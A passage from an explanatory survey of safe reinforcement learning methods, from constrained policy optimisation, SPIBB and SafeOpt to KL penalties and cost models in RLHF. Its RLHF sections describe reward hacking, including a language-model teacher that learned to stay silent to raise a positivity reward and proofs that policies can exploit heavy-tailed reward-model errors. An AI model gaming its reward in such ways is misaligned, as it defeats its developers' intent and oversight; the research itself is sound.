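Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe a way round this loss. An earlier method, C-TRPO, puts the barrier into the trust region instead of the objective. The size of an update is then its KL divergence plus a multiple $\beta$ of

$$D_B = \frac{b-a}{b} - \log\left(\frac{b-a}{b}\right) - 1,$$

where $b$ is the unspent part of the budget and $a$ is the predicted increase in cost. An update that would use half of what remains has a $D_B$ of 0.19. For one that would use 90 per cent it is 1.4, and for one that would use everything it is infinite. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, no update may use more than about 13 per cent of the unspent budget.

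Because $D_B$ depends on the share of the remaining budget, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but only in ever smaller steps. It therefore does not have to leave a fixed part of the budget unused. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a slow approach also leads to better policies, because an agent that reaches the limit too early can get stuck with a policy that is safe but collects little reward. If that is right, safety during training need not reduce the final reward.

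But C-TRPO still relies on predicted costs, and when a prediction error puts the policy over budget, it needs a recovery step like CPO's. It also learns slowly from its data. Milosevic and colleagues therefore propose C3PO, which replaces the barrier with a simple penalty that starts when the predicted increase in cost exceeds a fraction $w$ of the remaining budget. For example, if the budget is 25, the current cost is 15 and $w$ is 0.2, the penalty starts at an increase of 2. If the cost then rises to 17, the penalty starts at an increase of 1.6. If the cost is 30, which is over budget, the policy avoids the penalty only by cutting the predicted cost by the full 5 units.

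Milosevic and colleagues report that C3PO earns higher rewards and controls cost more tightly than existing methods that learn only from the current policy's data. But reward can outweigh a penalty, so C3PO permits unsafe policies during training. They intend it mainly for what they call safe convergence, where only the final policy must meet the constraint, as when training in a simulator, where a violation does no damage.

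## SPIBB: departing from a baseline policy only where the data support it

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) runs each new policy to collect fresh data, so it can detect and correct its mistakes. That is not always possible. A change to a medical treatment or a crop may take years to show its effect, and a company that has installed a policy on thousands of devices may be unable to replace it quickly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method for such cases. SPIBB learns from a fixed record of what a baseline policy did and departs from the baseline only where the record contains enough data.

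### Counting before changing

SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state in the recorded data. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold.

Suppose a warehouse robot has passed a junction 100 times, and the threshold is 20:

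| Route | Times tried | Estimated return | Baseline | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60 | 0.5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight on | 35 | 0.6 | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| Right | 5 | 0.9 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

An ordinary algorithm would always turn right, based on only five attempts. If those five were lucky and the true return is 0, the robot earns nothing, compared with 0.48 under the baseline and 0.54 under SPIBB. SPIBB and the baseline turn right equally often, so an error in the estimate for the right-hand route affects both equally. SPIBB therefore gains 0.06 over the baseline whatever that route's true return is, as long as the estimates for the other two routes are correct. With many states, an action's return also depends on what the robot does later, so SPIBB recalculates the estimates and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

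The same rule can stop the robot from reacting to near-failures. If all five right turns had ended within centimetres of a shelf, the robot would still turn right 10 per cent of the time under SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues therefore tested a variant in which the new policy may take a poorly tested action less often than the baseline, but never more often. With this variant, the robot would always go straight on after the five close calls. Giving up an action takes much less evidence than adopting one, which suits a robot learning from near-failures. The proof does not cover this variant, but it did better than the original in most of the tests.

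### What the guarantee is worth

For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat{G}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat{G}$ is the improvement over the baseline estimated from the recorded data. An earlier result of this kind applied only if the record contained enough examples of every action in every state. SPIBB doesn't require this because it copies the baseline wherever there are too few examples.

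As with CPO, the formula gives no useful figure at realistic settings. The main experiment had 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. With a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million.

### The worst one per cent of runs

In that experiment, an agent had to cross a five-by-five grid. It moved in its chosen direction 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped sideways or backwards. The baseline had an average return of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset, trained each method on it and measured the resulting policy, repeating this 100,000 times. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1 per cent.

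Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fell far below it in the worst runs, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a big dataset might contain only one or two examples of them, and one lucky outcome was enough to mislead the algorithm. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst runs, except when the original version was used with a low threshold and only ten recorded episodes. A method that penalises rarely tried actions matched SPIBB's average only with a penalty setting close to 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 it tended to ignore the goal. Another method, which plans for the worst environment consistent with the data, never went to the goal and stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data.

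SPIBB's advantage depends on the quality of the baseline. On randomly generated environments with a good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With a poor baseline, almost any change is an improvement, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce.

A robot with continuous sensor readings never encounters exactly the same state twice, so it cannot count how often an action was taken in each state. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead counted each recorded use of an action as a fraction between 0 and 1, depending on how close the recorded state was to the current one. The neural network version of SPIBB outperformed the baseline on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also did so in the worst 10 per cent of runs. The same network without SPIBB performed worse than the baseline on average, and its worst runs got the lowest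 possible score. This result depends on nearby states in the task being alike.

Two later papers relax SPIBB's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit that tightens as uncertainty about an action grows, so an action with 19 examples is no longer treated the same as one with none. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) covers records of human decisions, where nobody can write down the baseline. It estimates the baseline from the records and reports little loss of performance.

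### Safe means no worse in return

In this branch of research, a policy is safe if its average return is at least as high as the baseline's. If a delivery robot's return measures only parcels delivered, a policy that delivers 5 per cent more and hits twice as many people still counts as safe. The guarantee protects people only if the return includes a penalty for harming them. Even then, the guarantee applies to the average return, so extra deliveries can offset extra injuries.

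Copying the baseline also reproduces its faults. If the baseline causes an accident in one of every thousand right turns, and SPIBB has too few examples to change how often the robot turns right, the accidents will continue at that rate. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "safety" to mean several things. They address the risk of a bad decision based on too little data, and treat exploration in a hazardous environment as a separate problem.

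### Testing a candidate before using it

SPIBB restricts which policies the algorithm may consider, whereas high-confidence policy improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the algorithm propose any policy and then tests it on old data. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) describes this test and builds on it. The test estimates the new policy's return by reweighting the recorded returns, as in the delivery robot example for CPO, and then uses Student's t-test to compute a lower bound from their average. The agent uses the new policy only if this bound is at least as high as a required level, such as the baseline's return.

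Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, and the candidate policy's weighted returns from 400 episodes have an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.8. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound is about $0.55 - 1.65 \times 0.8/\sqrt{400} = 0.48$, so the candidate policy fails, although it is probably better. With 1,600 episodes and the same average and standard deviation, the bound rises to 0.52 and the candidate passes.

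The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is roughly normally distributed. This makes it unreliable for long episodes, where a few weights can be enormous, so Thomas and colleagues called policies that pass it "semi-safe". According to Laroche and colleagues, the data such methods need can grow exponentially with episode length. In the grid experiment, the method was nearly safe, but its policies performed well below the best policy.

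Cohen, Yu and Wright point out that the agent can also get stuck among similar policies. The estimates are most precise for candidates that resemble the policy that collected the data, so these are the most likely to pass the test. To avoid this, they use several different policies that have all passed, so that the next round of data covers more kinds of behaviour.

### Small noise around a baseline

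Unlike SPIBB, PI-SRL collects new data, but it stays close to what the baseline has already done. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) first record the baseline's behaviour as a memory of cases, each with a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the state's value. In a new state, the agent takes the action from the nearest stored case, with a small amount of random noise added. If a variation works better, the agent adds it to the memory.

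PI-SRL treats a state as unknown if the nearest case is more than a set distance away. The baseline then takes control and steers the agent back to familiar states. Wendl and colleagues also switch to a prior policy during an episode, but their trigger is expected cost. The agent learns nothing new without noise, but adding more increases the risk because the agent strays into unknown states more often as it discovers more. García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated company, where failure meant bankruptcy.

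PI-SRL's risk function measures only familiarity. It is 0 for known states and 1 for unknown ones. García and Fernández assume that no known state is a failure. If a cliff edge lies between a stored state and the agent, the agent may treat the ground beyond the edge as known. A near-failure in a known state leaves the risk at 0, so the agent can learn from it only if the near-failure also lowers the reward. The baseline must also be able to recover from states that it would never have entered on its own.

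### Learning only from safe behaviour

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) aim for an agent that never visits an unsafe state during training. All its experience comes from a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set of states. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must be random enough to try different actions. Designers can build it from an existing controller or train it on a dataset with no unsafe episodes.

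An agent that has never seen an unsafe state has no evidence that such states are bad, so it might overestimate the value of going there. Lim and colleagues counter this by tying the learned policy to the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ with a KL divergence penalty. For a finite number of actions, the result has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

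where $Q$ is the estimated return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that the behaviour policy never takes has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

An action that the behaviour policy takes very rarely has no such protection. If its probability is 0.1 per cent and its estimated return exceeds every other action's by $7\lambda$, the formula multiplies its weight by about 1,100, and the new policy takes it more than half the time. In practice the behaviour policy is usually a neural network, often with random noise added to its actions, so it gives almost every action some probability. Lim and colleagues concede that their method allows a small chance of visiting unsafe states, but report safer behaviour than comparable methods, with similar or better performance.

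### The reference policy of a language model

Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty. A language model is a policy whose action, in the simplest description, is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then trains to produce responses with a high predicted reward. As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, maximising this reward alone makes the responses worse, so the objective includes a penalty:

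$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after training on examples of good responses but before reinforcement learning. It stays fixed, so the penalty limits the total change, whereas CPO limits only the change in each update. The reward model learned from responses like those of the reference policy, and its predictions are less reliable for unusual text.

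*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lim and colleagues' policy has the same form.

### A rare disaster costs little

The KL penalty is an average, so it can be small even when a rare response becomes thousands of times more common. Suppose the reference policy gives a disastrous response with probability $q$ = one in a million, and training raises this to $p$ = one in a hundred without changing the relative probabilities of all other responses. The divergence is

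$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;=\; 0.092 - 0.010 \;\approx\; 0.08 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. In a million conversations, there would now be about 10,000 disasters instead of one. Making the disaster certain would cost 13.8 nats.

Training will make this change if the reward model overrates the disaster enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, the disaster's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred if it scores 0.92 above every other response, and to one half if it scores 1.38 above.

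Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses, and raising their frequency to one in a hundred adds about 10 or more to the average reward, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. Scores above 100,000 occur once in ten billion responses. Raising their frequency to one in ten thousand also adds about 10 or more, but with a divergence of only about 0.001 nats. A policy can therefore reach any average reward, however high, with almost no divergence, even if its responses are no more useful than before. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, the penalty works, and gradually weakening it makes the responses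 more useful.

The two publicly available reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best text they found was so improbable under the reference model that using it 1 per cent of the time would increase the KL divergence from that model by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

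Researchers have proposed two remedies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which limits how much extreme scores can raise a response's probability. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar responses. With that reward model, training worked better without a KL penalty than with one. This suggests that much of the danger comes from overrated responses, and that the penalty partly compensates for an overconfident reward model.

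### When the reference is only an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument against the penalty. Developers may trust the people whose writing a model imitates, but the penalty measures the trained policy's distance from the imitation. Suppose these people would never take a certain action, but the imitation takes it with probability 0.001 and the trained policy matches the imitation. The penalty is then zero, even though the trained policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

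An imitator's mistakes matter most in new situations. Its training data don't show what people do there, so a careful imitator has to assign some probability to many actions people would never take. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them more likely. Cohen and colleagues argue that an ideal imitator would be especially unlikely to rule out behaviour that a short computer program can describe, and that maximising reward is one such behaviour.

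The proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. For every program that describes how people behave, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximises reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, because the event has not happened yet. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the second program at least $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, of the weight it gives the first. A trained policy can then switch to maximising reward after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

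Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, a publicly available language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They set a strict limit on total divergence for each conversation instead of using a penalty. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Almost all the divergence came from the first few silences, and continuing the pattern added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above the 20-nat version in 89 per cent of cases and above the 10-nat version in 85 per cent.

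Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep silent like this in even that fraction of real conversations, so the trained policy was probably further from real people than from the model. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

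The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and the result was rude rather than catastrophic. No real system performs Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues accept that current models are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Kwa and colleagues' positive result does not rebut the argument, because it measures divergence from the reference model, not how well that model represents people.

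Cohen and colleagues would change the reference rather than replace KL divergence with another measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, for example, only the reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even if the reference copied trusted people perfectly. Their proposed reference, a pessimistic imitator, keeps every model of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the real people's behaviour.

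Where evidence is limited, SPIBB defers to its baseline policy and the pessimistic imitator defers to people. SPIBB can copy its baseline exactly, but the imitator needs people to keep telling it what they would do. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

### Safe RLHF: harm as a separate cost

A KL penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore measure harm separately, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Raters judge which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They also label each response safe or unsafe. A reward model learns from the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model learns from the harm judgements and safety labels. The cost model is meant to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

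Dai and colleagues would have liked to require a cost of at most zero for every response. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, they limit the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They enforce it with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier and keep the KL penalty as well. Because costs can be negative, very harmless responses can make up for harmful ones. With $d = 0$, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9.

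Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. Human raters judged that the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and they also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, and none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

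The cost model is a weak point because training can reduce only the harm this model detects. In the last round, its classifications matched the raters' safety labels in 86 per cent of test cases. Dai and colleagues also studied only single responses, not longer conversations. Harmful responses during this kind of training do little damage because they reach only raters and other neural networks. That would not be true of a model that runs code on real computer systems while it learns.

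### A test before release, and other successors

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample, so a model that seems to meet the limit may exceed it. HC-RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a statistical test like the one in high-confidence policy improvement. It sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the others under a deliberately strict limit. It then calculates an upper bound on the average cost of the model's responses to the prompts it set aside. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

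The test is easier here than for a robot because the new model can answer the test prompts directly, so old data need not be reweighted. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the developer can cap the chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit, though with the t-test this guarantee is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed. They report good results with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee covers average cost over similar prompts, as measured by the cost model, so it does not rule out rare disasters or harm that the cost model fails to detect.

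Other successors change different parts of Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, so harmless responses cannot as easily offset very harmful ones. It also describes SafeDPO (2025), which solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model generates its response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also take images as input.

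## SafeOpt: growing a safe set from a safe starting point

Unlike SPIBB, which learns from a fixed record, SafeOpt chooses its own experiments, one at a time, and runs only those that earlier results indicate are safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed it for problems such as medical treatment, where doctors want the best setting of a device but must not try a harmful one. They tested it on artificial data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Later researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with states or whole policies in place of settings. The safety guarantee holds only if the user knows how quickly results can change from one setting to the next, which is rarely the case.

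### Predicting a score and its uncertainty

Suppose an engineer wants to tune a setting $x$, such as how strongly a drone corrects errors in its position. Each test measures a score $f(x)$, usually with some noise, and every setting tested must score at least a limit $h$. The engineer starts with one or more settings known to be safe.

SafeOpt models the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the scores of similar settings as correlated. From the measurements so far, it computes a prediction $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ for every setting, including those nobody has tested. The standard deviation is small near measured settings and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt turns the two numbers into a range of plausible scores with a lower end $\ell_t$ and an upper end $u_t$:

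$$\ell_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x).$$

A larger factor $\beta_t$ makes the ranges wider and the algorithm more cautious. New measurements can narrow a range but never widen it, because SafeOpt keeps only the scores that have been plausible at every step so far.

The engineer must also supply a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the score can change per unit of $x$. SafeOpt admits a new setting $x$ to the safe set if some setting $x'$ already in the set satisfies

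$$\ell_t(x') - L\,|x - x'| \ge h.$$

The left-hand side is the lowest score that the new setting can have, given the range at $x'$. SafeOpt then picks its next test from two overlapping groups within the safe set:

- Potential maximisers are settings that could still be the best. The upper end of their range is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.
- Potential expanders are settings that could enlarge the safe set. If such a setting scored at the upper end of its range, the rule above would admit at least one new setting.

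SafeOpt tests whichever of these settings has the widest range. If $\beta_t$ and $L$ are correct, then with a high probability set by the user, it avoids unsafe settings and approaches the best setting it can safely reach. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives these rules in full and examines what happens when $\beta_t$ or the assumptions behind it are wrong.

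### A worked example with a near-failure

Suppose the settings are the whole numbers from 0 to 20 and the limit is $h = 0$. The engineer knows that setting 10 is safe and that the score changes by at most 3 points per step. Before any test, the Gaussian process predicts a score of 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 4, and the correlation between two settings falls by a tenth with each step between them. The factor $\beta_t$ is 2, and there is no measurement noise.

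The drone first tests setting 10 and scores 6. Two steps away, the score can be no lower than $6 - 2 \times 3 = 0$, so SafeOpt includes settings 8 to 12 in the safe set. Of these, settings 8 and 12 have the widest ranges of plausible scores. SafeOpt tests setting 8, and the drone scores 0.5, a near-failure. The table shows the ranges before and after this test.

| Setting | After testing 10 | After testing 8 as well |
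|---|---|---|
| 7 (not admitted) | −1.1 to 9.9 | −1.1 to 3.9 |
| 8 | 0.2 to 9.6 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.9 to 8.9 | 1.9 to 5.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 1.9 to 8.9 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
| 12 | 0.2 to 9.6 | 0.2 to 9.6 |

SafeOpt cannot admit setting 7, because the result at setting 8 guarantees only that it would score at least $0.5 - 3 = -2.5$. Testing setting 9 would not help, because even if it scored 5.8, the highest score now plausible, setting 7 could still score as low as −0.2. The drone therefore never tries a setting below 8.

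The near-failure also makes it unnecessary to test setting 9. That setting might have scored 8.9 before, but now it can't beat the 6 points of setting 10, so SafeOpt tests setting 12 next. If setting 12 scores 7.5, settings 13 and 14 are guaranteed at least 4.5 and 1.5 points, and the safe set grows to the right.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Engineers usually derive a controller from a model of the machine and then adjust it by hand on the real one. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt to tune a controller automatically. They started with a safe controller that performed poorly and let SafeOpt search for better settings on a flying quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They report that the tuning was fast and safe and needed no human intervention.

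The theoretical guarantee does not cover these flights. According to Fiedler and colleagues, this version of SafeOpt used no Lipschitz constant to compute the safe set, and it fixed $\beta_t$ at 2 instead of calculating it. It relied on the Gaussian process alone, treating a setting as safe if the lower end of that setting's own range cleared the limit. In the worked example, this version would also have tried setting 8, whose range started at 0.2. With a factor of 3, the range would have started at −2.2, and SafeOpt would not have tried the setting.

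SafeOpt also assumes that a setting's score stays the same, and it never removes a setting from the safe set. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) point out in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* that wear or a change in how people use the machine can break this assumption. A setting that was safe with new rotors may become unsafe as they wear.

The method suits controllers with only a few parameters because it compares all settings on a grid. With 20 values per parameter, five parameters give 3.2 million combinations and ten give about 10 trillion. A neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more.

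### States the agent has to travel to

An engineer can go from any setting to any other between two flights, but a rover has to drive from one place to the next. A safe place is useful only if a safe route leads there and another leads away. In 2016 Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended SafeOpt to this problem with a method called SafeMDP. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the same principle and admit a state only if it meets three conditions:

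- Its worst plausible safety value clears the limit.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- The agent can get back to that set without passing through any state that lacks a safety certificate.

Like Moldovan and Abbeel's grid explorer, the agent here must keep a way back, but it must also learn from measurements which states are themselves dangerous.

Gaussian processes make such methods slow because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm by Murali and colleagues, replaces the Gaussian process with an average of the measurements within a radius $\lambda$ of each state. A new measurement changes only a few running totals for nearby states, so an update takes the same time regardless of how much data the agent has.

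The drawback of averaging is that the error bound can never fall below $L\lambda$, however much data is collected, because the average includes measurements from neighbouring states whose true values may differ by up to that much. In one experiment, on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, $L\lambda$ was 0.08. The paper's formula then gives an error bound of 0.33 after one measurement in the neighbourhood and 0.10 after a hundred. The safe set therefore grows in smaller steps and needs more measurements than with a Gaussian process.

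Murali and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent starts in a safe state, knows where each action leads and knows $L$.

Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on a 40-by-40-cell map of Martian terrain, counting slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. They also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states and the earlier method 674. The map has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells.

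The value of $L$ on Mars was the same as on the artificial grid, so it did not come from knowledge of the terrain. That value implies that a cell next to a 29-degree slope must have a slope between about 25 and 32 degrees. The edge of a crater could easily break that rule, in which case the proof would no longer apply.

### ActSafe: a safe set of policies

A robot that moves continuously may be unable to stop in a safe state, so knowing which states are safe is not enough. In 2017 Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues therefore required the policy to be stable, meaning that it always brings the system back towards a resting point. The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step. If it falls throughout a region bounded by a line of equal "energy", the system cannot leave that region.

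As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, point out that this method needs a simulator that can supply the outcome of an action from any chosen state, whereas a real robot would first have to get there. Their own algorithm learns how the robot moves from ordinary episodes, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It treats a policy $\pi$ as safe if

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

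where $\mathcal{Q}_n$ contains every model of the robot that is still plausible after $n$ episodes, $J_c$ is the expected cost of an episode and $d$ is the safety budget. ActSafe never has to list the safe policies, because it can check this condition while searching for the next one. That makes neural network policies possible.

ActSafe learns in two phases. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs safe policies that visit the states where its model is least certain. The new data rule out some of the pessimistic models, so more policies meet the safety condition. In the second phase, ActSafe maximises reward among the safe policies.

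The guarantee requires a set of initial policies that are known to be safe, Gaussian noise, and bounds on how sharply the robot's movements and the cost can vary. Then, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and the final policy is almost as good as the best reachable one. If episodes become twice as long, the proof requires at least 64 times as many of them to find such a policy.

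In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used a version with Gaussian processes, which is close to the theory, on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole attached to a moving cart. ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A variant that relied on the model's average prediction did incur costs, but it ended with a higher reward.

A version for robots that steer by camera images replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and treats each as one plausible model. It had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. When the only reward was for reaching a goal, it also did much better than a variant that never explored to gain information.

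However, the camera-based agent had no safe policy to start from. As and colleagues let it collect data for 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of the total, before safety violations counted. They compare this to a supervised training period in a controlled setting. For a real robot, those steps could be the most dangerous part of training, and the guarantee does not cover them.

### Sampling a few plausible models

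Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is usually intractable, so ActSafe's practical version only approximates it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw $M$ models at random from the Gaussian process before training. They adjust each model as data come in so that it stays within the plausible range. A policy may run only if its expected cost is at least a small margin below the budget under all $M$ models.

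This works if at least one of the models is close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, this is the case when

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-k\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the real robot may differ from the initial model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ becomes stricter. Even without the $\phi$ term, a robot with four state variables and $B = 5$ would need more than $10^{22}$ models for 95 per cent confidence. Vignola and colleagues call the formula a conservative worst case and find that far fewer models are enough in practice. Their experiments support the safety of runs with fewer models, but they have not proved it.

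Unlike ActSafe, their algorithm maximises reward from the first episode, but it requires each policy to visit states whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum. This requirement has no effect if the highest-reward policy already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn and exploration ends. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER replaces the requirement with an uncertainty bonus added to the reward. On the pendulum, the algorithm with the requirement reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

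In both the pendulum and cart tasks, the algorithm stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint in both. Vignola and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a pile of tyres. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. The algorithm improved on that policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. This test had three runs and used neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

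### The smoothness bound

All these guarantees depend on numbers that the user has to supply. SafeOpt needs the Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound $B$ on the score function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm grows with the size of the function and with how sharply it varies, relative to the correlations that the Gaussian process assumes. The correct factor $\beta_t$ is $B$ plus an allowance for measurement noise.

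The worked example had no noise, so $\beta_t$ should have been at least as large as the norm. No function with a norm below 2.4 can score 6 at setting 10 and 0.5 at setting 8, so the factor of 2 was too small. But the engineer could discover this only by testing setting 8. A bound can be too low even when it is consistent with every measurement taken so far.

Fiedler and colleagues found that all previous implementations of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the correct factor with a guess, usually 2, 3 or 4. To see how much this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one randomly generated function, from random safe starting points:

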